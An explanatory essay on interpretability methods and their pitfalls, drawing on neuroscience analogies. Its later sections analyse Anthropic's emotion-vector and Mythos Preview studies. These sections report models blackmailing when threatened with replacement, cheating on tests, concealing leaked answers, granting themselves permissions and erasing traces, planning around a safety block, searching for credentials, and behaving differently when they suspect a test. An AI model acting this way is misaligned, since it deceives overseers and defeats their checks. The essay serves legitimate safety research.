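Researchers usually choose autoencoder features by how their activity varies with a behaviour, then use them to change that behaviour. Guo and colleagues tested this practice on four language models, with tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B answered "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The team picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but their overall results also suggest that a feature's rank can be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

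As an alternative to activation statistics, they used the model's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each activation changes slightly:

predicted effect = average over prompts of (change to the activations × gradient of the output)

The multiplication is done number by number, and the products are added up. When removing a feature had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases. A linear fit using only activations was right in 17–35%.

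That is worse than chance, partly because of how the team counted. The linear fit read each feature only at the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no effect for features that were active only earlier, and the team counted those predictions as wrong. Averaging activity over all the tokens removed most of this problem, but the fit still overstated the effects overall. Most of the gradient's predictions also failed when the team steered with five times a feature's highest observed activation.

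Choosing features by the size of their effect has a different weakness. In some models a single component dominates the activations, and removing any feature that helps reconstruct that component does a lot of damage. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that selecting features with large ablation effects often picks these features, and that they differ between training runs. A large effect therefore does not by itself show that a feature represents anything in particular.

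### Silencing a songbird's Nif

Interventions can also point to the wrong region. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied Nif, a small area in the zebra finch brain that sends signals to HVC, which controls the timing of the bird's song. In five adult males, they injected a neuron-silencing drug into Nif on both sides of the brain. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were disordered, like the babbling of young birds or of adults without an HVC. Injections slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no such effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

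From that evidence alone, a researcher would conclude that Nif helps to produce the song. But when the team destroyed Nif in five other birds, their songs were much like the originals when they sang again two days later. To see what happened in between, the team destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, HVC's activity dropped at once and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The songs had recovered by the next day, and HVC's activity returned to its earlier pattern over the following days.

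Otchy and colleagues think that HVC can produce the song without information from Nif, but needs time to adjust to losing that input. They call an area like Nif "permissive", in contrast to an "instructive" area, which supplies information or computation that the behaviour requires. A simulation in which HVC's neurons gradually became easier to activate reproduced the recovery, though the team could not rule out other explanations.

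They found the same conflict in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex with a drug ruined the skill, but rats with permanent damage there still had it. One rat that took part in both experiments lost the skill under the drug but performed as before when tested ten days after the permanent damage.

Permanent lesions are not always the better guide, because recovery could mean either that the damaged area was never directly involved or that another area took over, as *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out. Eye movements are an example of the second possibility. *Methods matter* explains that electrically stimulating either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, makes the eyes move. In animals, destroying one causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying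 both causes a lasting one. Since either structure can produce eye movements, a lesion in one would wrongly suggest that it has little to do with them.

Ablation in a network resembles the drug more than the lesion, because the model's parameters stay fixed and later layers cannot adjust over days. An ablated component may therefore seem to perform a function that a later layer performs, because the ablation gives that layer unusual input and causes it to fail. Replacing an activation with its average, or with its value on another ordinary text, can reduce this problem but does not remove it.

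### Compensation after ablation

Networks can still compensate within a single run. Suppose an attention head adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and a later head adds nothing as long as the first one works. If ablating the first head causes the later one to add 2 points, the score falls by only 1. Measuring the first head's importance by that fall underestimates its contribution by two-thirds. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and others that found such backup behaviour in large language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Rushing and Nanda, who found that the amount of compensation varies from one input to another. An average over many inputs can therefore mix cases where removing the head has no effect with cases where it lowers the score a lot.

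The result of an ablation can also depend on the autoencoder. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated features tied to one word. This is the simplest case, because there is little dispute about what such a feature represents. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer, ablating these features lowered the model's score for the word significantly more than ablating other features of similar strength did.

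Cho and colleagues also used the activations at the same layer to check whether the word stayed near its earlier rank among the model's candidates for the next word. With the LlamaScope family of autoencoders, the word stayed within about twice its earlier rank for 96–98% of features. With the GemmaScope family, the figure was 62% and 71% in two models and 91% in a third. A high percentage suggests that other features at that layer carry the same information. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference between the families mainly to autoencoder training. But the main LlamaScope results come from Llama models and the GemmaScope results from Gemma models, so the models could explain part of it. Either way, a researcher who finds that a feature is necessary should repeat the test before claiming the same for a similar feature from another autoencoder.

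### A patch that activates a dormant pathway

Compensation hides real effects, while patching can produce an effect that the model does not normally rely on. Researchers often patch along a single direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can mislead. If A and B are the activations on two prompts and v is a direction of length 1, patching from A into B gives

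patched B = B + (A·v − B·v) v

where A·v is A's score along v.

Suppose the activation consists of two numbers. The first differs between the two prompts, but no later layer uses it. The second is zero on both prompts, but changing it would change the answer. Let the activations be A = (1, 0) and B = (−1, 0), and let v be the direction halfway between the two axes, (0.71, 0.71). A scores 0.71 along v and B scores −0.71, a difference of 1.41. Adding 1.41 × v, or (1, 1), to B gives (0, 1), which changes the answer because the second number is no longer zero.

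The patch changes the answer by raising the second number from 0 to 1, although the model was not using the patched direction on either prompt. A researcher could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses this direction. The prompts differ in the first number, which has no effect on the answer, and the patch turns that difference into a change in the second number, which was 0 on both prompts. Copying the whole activation from A would reveal the mistake, because B would become (1, 0) and the answer would stay the same.

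The team found this illusion in GPT-2 small when it had to choose the right name, and in tests of factual recall. They expect it to be common in the parts of a model between two components that pass information to each other. They do not reject the method, though. On the same naming task, they found a direction that encoded the position of a name, and confirmed with further experiments that the model used it.

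### A microprocessor that neuroscience could not explain

It is hard to know how often these methods mislead, because nobody fully understands how a brain or a large language model works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each game as a behaviour and the chip's 3,510 transistors as its neurons.

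Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time to see which ones it needed to run each of three video games. About 1,560 were necessary for all three games, and about as many had no effect on any of them. Some were necessary for only one game, but calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. It helps with a small operation, such as adding two digits, and the code of one game may happen to depend on that operation when the others do not.

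Recording activity was no more informative. The activity of a few transistors varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although none of them had a direct role in setting it. Other methods, including a search for patterns across all the transistors, found real structure but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

A microprocessor differs from a brain in many ways, such as having a central clock and losing whole functions when one part fails. The three games are also a small set of behaviours, and they differ in too many ways to isolate any single operation. Better experiments might have produced more accurate labels. Even so, the study shows that a component can pass a test of selectivity or necessity and still get the wrong label.

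### Labels based on what a feature does

A feature's label usually describes the text that activates it, which can differ from the feature's effect on what the model writes next. For example, if a feature is active on questions about countries and makes city names more likely, "questions about countries" would be a good label for inferring what the model has read, but "city names" would be better for predicting what it will write.

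Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, labelled features by their effects on the model's output, using two methods. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the model's final layer to find the words the feature directly promotes. The second amplifies the feature and records which words become more likely. A language model then writes a description from the list of words. When the team steered the model with a feature and compared the resulting text with the candidate descriptions, labels based on effects matched it better than labels based on activating passages. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence were best at matching the steered text and at predicting which inputs activate the feature.

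In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov scored each feature on how well it captured patterns in the input and on how clearly it affected the output. Few features scored highly on both, and steering worked two to three times better once they had discarded features with little effect on the output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), Liu and Deng interpret features from the model's weights without any activation data, then check the results by ablation.

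An output label fits a feature only if the feature has roughly the same effect each time, which is often untrue. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's output. Few features had a consistent effect in one direction. Features tied to fixed information, such as a fact about a person, differed from features involved in context-dependent operations, whose effects were mostly spread out. For these context-dependent features, a list of the words a feature promotes in one set of prompts may be as misleading as a list of the passages that most activate it in one collection of text.

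### Five principles for moving from observation to mechanism

Hu and colleagues compared the history of neuroscience with that of interpretability and proposed five principles for inferring how a network works. They also proposed a preliminary principle that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it.

1. Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the same information remains in the rest of the population without it.
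2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses. Researchers can test this by removing the information and seeing whether later steps change.
3. Distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. A proposed role should predict where and when an intervention will have an effect, and what should stay the same.
4. Work out how the components depend on one another. In mice preparing a movement, activity in a motor area on one side of the brain recovered quickly after researchers silenced that side, but not after they silenced both sides. The two sides are therefore partly redundant, and each can restore the other.
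5. Look for what stays the same across tasks, models and training runs, then reconsider the unit of explanation. If features change between runs but the space they span does not, the space may be the better unit.

Applying the third principle would have exposed the songbird mistake, since a theory that Nif stores part of the song predicts a lasting deficit. It would help less with the microprocessor, where a researcher first has to think of "adding" as a possible role. The principles also don't specify how much evidence is enough, and Hu and colleagues have not tested whether researchers who follow them make fewer mistakes.

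None of the five criteria requires researchers to measure how often a component is active when the process is absent, so a feature could meet all of them and still be active mostly on text without the concept.

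## Reading a language model's state from its active features

Developers now infer what a language model was representing on a particular occasion from which of its features were active. Two Anthropic publications from April 2026 give detailed examples. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) linked directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to emotions such as desperation. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026), a report on tests of a more capable model, used similar directions and sparse autoencoder features to interpret episodes in which the model broke rules. Both teams also changed the activations and recorded the effects, so they have better evidence than most brain studies provide that the directions affect behaviour. They have much less evidence about how often the directions are active when the supposed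 state is absent.

### Vectors for 171 emotion words

Sofroniew's team listed 171 emotion words and had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight. Each story followed a character who felt the emotion, but the prompt forbade the word itself and its synonyms. The team recorded activations about two-thirds of the way through the model, skipped the first 49 tokens of each story, and calculated

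emotion vector = average activation over that emotion's stories − average over all the emotions

The "desperate" vector is a difference in means between the "desperate" stories and the stories about other emotions, so it includes everything that sets the "desperate" stories apart. Desperate characters tend to have debts, deadlines and few options. The words the vector promoted most included "urgent" and "bankrupt", and "bankrupt" describes a situation rather than a feeling. To reduce such confounds, the team removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues, but they accept that some probably remain.

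They then tested the vectors on other text. In large collections of documents and chats, the passages that activated each vector most strongly fitted its label. The vectors also responded to emotions that a message only implied. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. The "terrified" vector was more active in the model's later layers when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg. The wording was otherwise identical, so the vector must reflect what the message means. The user feels great in both versions, so the vector was tracking the danger rather than the user's mood.

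The same vectors responded to the feelings of users, fictional characters and the Assistant, the character that the model plays in conversation, so an active vector does not show whose emotion is involved. Some vectors were also active too often to distinguish one conversation from another. The "loving" vector was active for all 12 of the team's test messages, whose topics ranged from a child's first steps to a break-in.

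The vectors also mostly tracked the emotion most relevant to the next few words rather than a lasting mood. The team tried to find a direction for a speaker's underlying state by training a classifier on dialogues in which speakers showed, hid or had no occasion to express an emotion. It chose the right emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. On natural documents, though, its strongest activations came from passages with little emotional content. It had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues, which testing only on similar dialogues would not have revealed.

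### Steering toward desperation

A test of preferences gave the best match between a vector's activation and its effect. The team had the model choose between activities in 4,032 pairings and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating like those of chess players. The "blissful" vector was more active for activities the model chose often (a correlation of 0.71), and the "hostile" vector for those it rejected (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, how strongly a vector's activation correlated with preference predicted the effect of steering with it (a correlation of 0.85).

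The team also used a blackmail scenario. The model plays an email assistant at a company and learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version showed too much awareness of being tested ever to blackmail him. They steered at a strength of 5% of the typical size of the activations:

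| Vector | Steering away | No steering | Steering toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector lowered the rate of blackmail, so steering does not raise it in every direction. The "desperate" and "calm" vectors therefore contain something that affects this decision. The team says many other representations presumably do too.

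The evidence from the model's ordinary activity is weaker. The team ran each of six versions of the scenario 50 times and found more "desperate" activity in the versions that led to more blackmail. Activity on the prompt is the same in all 50 runs of a version, so the comparison has only six data points. The activity may also reflect the feelings of other people in the prompt. In one transcript, "desperate" activity jumped when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his secret.

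Steering had similar effects on seven programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering toward it. The same shift for "calm" lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%, but steering toward "calm" also made the model more likely to go along with users' doubtful claims. On one task, steering toward "desperate" made the model cheat more often without any visible sign of emotion in its writing. Someone who read only the text would not have noticed the change, which is a good reason to look at activations.

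Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using emotion vectors as live monitors, so that strong desperation or anger could prompt a closer look at the model's output. This would require knowing how often the vectors are highly active in harmless conversations. The "desperate" vector was also active when a user wrote about an eviction notice, and when the model noted how much of its token budget it had used in a long coding session. In a sample of training transcripts with the highest activity on some emotion vectors, most cases involved text meant to be emotional, such as role-play, or emotional material the model was reading. This suggests that the vectors have low precision for detecting the Assistant's own reactions, but the team gives no rate.

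The team claims that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that internal representations of emotion concepts make it behave like a person under the influence of an emotion. They do not claim that it feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions? (2026)* doubts that even the functional comparison fits well, because human emotions have variable neural signatures, whereas Claude has a consistent vector for each emotion. The vectors also alter the model's output without the changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that accompany emotion in animals. The consistency is partly a product of the method, since averaging 1,200 stories yields one vector per word even if the model represents several kinds of fear.

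### Flagging transcripts by their highest activation

During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used features to search for misbehaviour. An automated pipeline used contrast pairs to find sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. The researchers flagged a sampled transcript if a feature's highest activation in it was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A language model grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers discarded groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as Mythos Preview reading about deception or writing fiction. They read the most worrying groups themselves.

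The threshold limits false alarms to about 1% per feature, provided the new transcripts resemble the calibration set. They need to be similar in length because longer transcripts have more chances to produce an extreme value. If a pipeline used 50 features that varied independently, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. That rate is acceptable if people then read the flagged transcripts. The flags would be a poor basis for estimating how often the model deceives, and Anthropic does not use them that way. The share of flagged transcripts that turned out to involve the concept would estimate the flags' precision, but it is not reported.

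Anthropic fixed some of the problems it found in this way but never used feature activity as a direct training signal. This was sensible, because penalising the activity could teach a model to misbehave without activating the feature. Monitoring the feature would then miss the most important cases.

In one flagged episode, a bug left the model without the tool it needed to delete some files, and it found another way to complete the task. As it considered this workaround, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic infers that the model represented the workaround as morally wrong, and worries that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore such restrictions. But the feature might also respond to regret, apologies or any irreversible loss of data. Checking its activity when a model deletes files with permission would distinguish between these possibilities.

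### Features active during misconduct

Anthropic also examined episodes in which early versions of the model acted recklessly or hid what they had done. The evidence is strongest where the motive is already clear from what the model wrote. In one episode, the model had instructions not to read certain records, but a badly written search accidentally showed it the answer to its task. It submitted the answer without disclosing this. It also widened the margin of error, writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active as it did so.

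This episode includes a small control, because no worrying features were active when the model wrote the faulty search and several became active once the answer appeared. But someone reading only the transcript would also infer concealment. As in Poldrack's analysis, activity adds little when the prior probability is already high.

In another episode, the interpretation depended more on the features. The model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have, then removed the traces. It wrote that it removed them to keep later comparisons of the files clean, which Anthropic calls technically plausible. Features for concealment and manipulation were active, and Anthropic treated the episode as a cover-up. The model had earlier described its method as "sneaky", which supports this reading. However, programmers and coding models often remove temporary changes for innocent reasons. Anthropic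 does not report how often the "concealment" feature is active during innocent clean-ups, so it is unclear how much its activity adds to the evidence here.

A third case shows why the topic of a passage and the model's attitude to it need separate evidence. After a safety check blocked one of the model's actions, the model agreed with the block and then planned a way round it. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, although the plan mentioned none of these. A second tool, which translates activations into sentences, described the plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Even this weaker claim is uncertain, because the block had just made policy violations a subject of the conversation, and the policy violation feature might have been active for that reason alone.

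Anthropic is similarly cautious about an episode in which the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. Features for unsafe code and data leaks were active. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model represented its actions as risky, but says there is no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

### Features that can encourage or prevent misconduct

Steering showed that even a well-labelled feature can be a poor guide to what a model will do next. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for "unsafe and risky code" in the credentials episode, the model stopped searching, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. If the feature simply caused unsafe behaviour, the model would have searched more persistently. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but the model carried on with the task by ordinary means instead of refusing.

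In some other settings, strengthening a feature moderately made misconduct more common, and strengthening it further made misconduct rarer. Anthropic proposes that such features represent both a forbidden action and its badness, so that a little activity makes the action more likely to come up and a lot of activity leads to a refusal. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all negative and intense, which supports this proposal. But the similarity is slight. The closest three ("hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged") each had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the feature, so each accounts for less than 2% of its squared length.

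High activity in this feature is therefore evidence that the model is representing something dangerous. It does not show whether the model is about to do it or refuse to do it, so a monitor that treated the activity as a sign of bad intent would also flag refusals. The feature's role may also change during training. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed over the later stages of training, so researchers need to recheck a feature's role in each new version of a model.

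### Emotions or situations

Anthropic researchers studying destructive actions in coding sessions found a surprising effect of emotion vectors. They took real internal transcripts that ended in a destructive action, such as deleting files the user had not asked to delete, cut each one off just before that action, and had the model continue it many times. Adding vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did vectors for traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious".

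The researchers found the same pattern without steering when they compared steps before destructive actions with steps before harmless deliberation in otherwise similar transcripts. Positive emotion vectors were more active before the destructive actions, and negative ones were less active. This comparison includes cases without the behaviour, but Anthropic reports differences in average activity, which do not show how often a "relaxed" vector is just as active before a harmless action.

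Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, sees a tension between this result and another in the same system card. When the model repeatedly failed at a task, its "desperate" vector became more active, and that activity fell once the model found a shortcut, even a dishonest one. Negative emotion therefore seems to lead to cheating in one part of the card and to prevent destructive actions in another.

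Peiris suggests that the model represents situations, such as having few options left or being under observation. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector extracted from emotional stories would capture part of this representation. Several findings fit this view. The vectors for "paranoid", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, both made the model more careful. In one episode, the vectors for hope and satisfaction became more active as the model presented an incorrect proof, which makes sense if they track the situation of presenting finished work. The Tylenol result and the word "bankrupt" are also consistent with it.

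But the two results do not contradict each other. Desperation and frustration are different emotions, and someone might cheat out of desperation and be careless when relaxed. Peiris replies that explaining each case by a different emotion makes the theory hard to refute. The situational theory is also hard to refute, since researchers can describe a suitable situation after almost any result. Peiris also misdescribes the evidence by claiming that steering toward desperation changed the tone of the output but not the behaviour. Sofroniew's team found more cheating with no visible change in tone.

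Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to the concealment episodes, for which Anthropic published only features and translated activations. If the vectors showed nothing unusual while the concealment features were strongly active, monitoring emotion vectors would miss some of the most serious misconduct. That would be useful to know, but it would not decide between the theories, because Sofroniew's team never claimed that emotions cause all misconduct. A better test would use a factorial set of stories, including calm characters with no way out and desperate characters with plenty of options, to show whether the "desperate" vector responds to the character's desperation or to the lack of options.

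Another explanation is that steering works through vocabulary. *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* reports that steering three smaller models along axes of pleasantness and intensity changed how often they refused requests or flattered users. It attributes such effects to "lexical mediation", meaning that steering acts through particular words. That could account for changes in refusal, which often depends on how a reply begins, but it seems less likely to explain why a model writes an ordinary-looking program that cheats.

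### Signs that a model suspects a test

If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Anthropic therefore looked for suspicion that Mythos Preview did not put into words. The researchers first removed simulated conversations that mentioned testing openly. In the rest, they applied an activation verbaliser, which translates activations into sentences, just before each of the model's replies. A language model then judged whether the sentences described a test.

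| Replies in simulated tests | Share |
|---|---|
| No sign of awareness | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Awareness of being tested | 7.6% |

In most of the 7.6%, the model had not mentioned a test. Of the separate conversations, 28.7% contained at least some unspoken awareness.

Unlike most of the other analyses, this one has a control. In about 2,700 replies from real coding sessions inside the company, the method flagged unspoken awareness in seven, or 0.3%. It therefore flagged awareness about 29 times as often in tests as in real use. This is strong evidence that the method distinguishes these two sets of conversations, but weaker evidence that it detects suspicion, because the sets also differ in subject. The tests included shutdown threats, a suicidal customer and an illegal marketplace selling uranium, while the real sessions were about code.

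Anthropic acknowledges that false readings could be more common in tense real conversations. If their rate in those conversations were 3% instead of 0.3%, about two-fifths of the 7.6% could be false. Real conversations about crises or crime would make a better comparison set.

Anthropic also tried a second method, a vector built from prompts that did or did not announce a test. It gave only limited support, because its readings were noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser's. The published examples are ones that both methods flagged, which makes each more convincing, but both methods could still be responding to how artificial the prompt looks.

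When the researchers also suppressed three related vectors in an earlier version of the model, it mentioned tests less often and misbehaved somewhat more, mainly by helping with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly. Suppressing vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller effects or no significant effect. Some of the model's good behaviour in tests therefore seems to depend on the three related vectors. The experiment does not confirm the 7.6%, which came from the verbaliser.

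### Tools that turn activations into text

Anthropic made the verbaliser by training an earlier version of Mythos Preview to write a summary of the content of the activations at one token. Anthropic warns that the tool can invent details, but regards repeated mentions of a concept, especially at several tokens, as "solid evidence" that the model represents it.

In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two other verbalisers on two models with about 8 billion parameters each. On a standard benchmark of factual questions, the better verbaliser answered 64% correctly from the activations of Llama 3. The same model scored 64% when it had only the original text and no activations. A high score on this benchmark therefore does not show that a verbaliser reveals anything that the text does not.

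The team then trained a model on biographies of invented people. When the details matched what one might guess from a name, such as a likely country of origin, the verbalisers often got them right. When the team shuffled the details, accuracy fell sharply, and the verbalisers' answers fitted what one might guess from the names better than the facts the model had learned. When the details themselves were made up, accuracy was zero, even after the team trained a verbaliser on similar biographies. A simple classifier got 25% of these details right, compared with 10% for guessing, so the activations contained information that the verbalisers failed to report.

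These results do not carry over directly to Anthropic's tool, which uses a different training method and a far more capable model. Li's team also tested facts, not states such as suspicion. But the problem could be harder to notice there, because the verbaliser comes from an earlier version of the same model, so its guesses about a conversation will often agree with the model's own representations. Consistency across tokens is also a weak safeguard, because neighbouring activations carry much of the same context and the same verbaliser reads them all. A useful control would be to give a similar model the transcript without the activations and count how often it describes the conversation as a test. If it did so for about 7.6% of the test replies and 0.3% of the coding replies, the activations would have added nothing.

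The same control would help with a training episode in which the model deleted a test file that its own change had broken and left this out of its report. At about a tenth of the tokens, the verbaliser produced comments about a grader, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The model never mentioned grading, and Anthropic found no autoencoder feature for it. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suggested that the autoencoder might be too small to have learned such a feature. This is possible, since autoencoders miss many concepts, but the verbaliser could also have got the idea of a grader from the text of the instructions, which said that most of the model's reward depended on making the failing tests pass. Anthropic did not test whether the supposed awareness of a grader affected what the model did.
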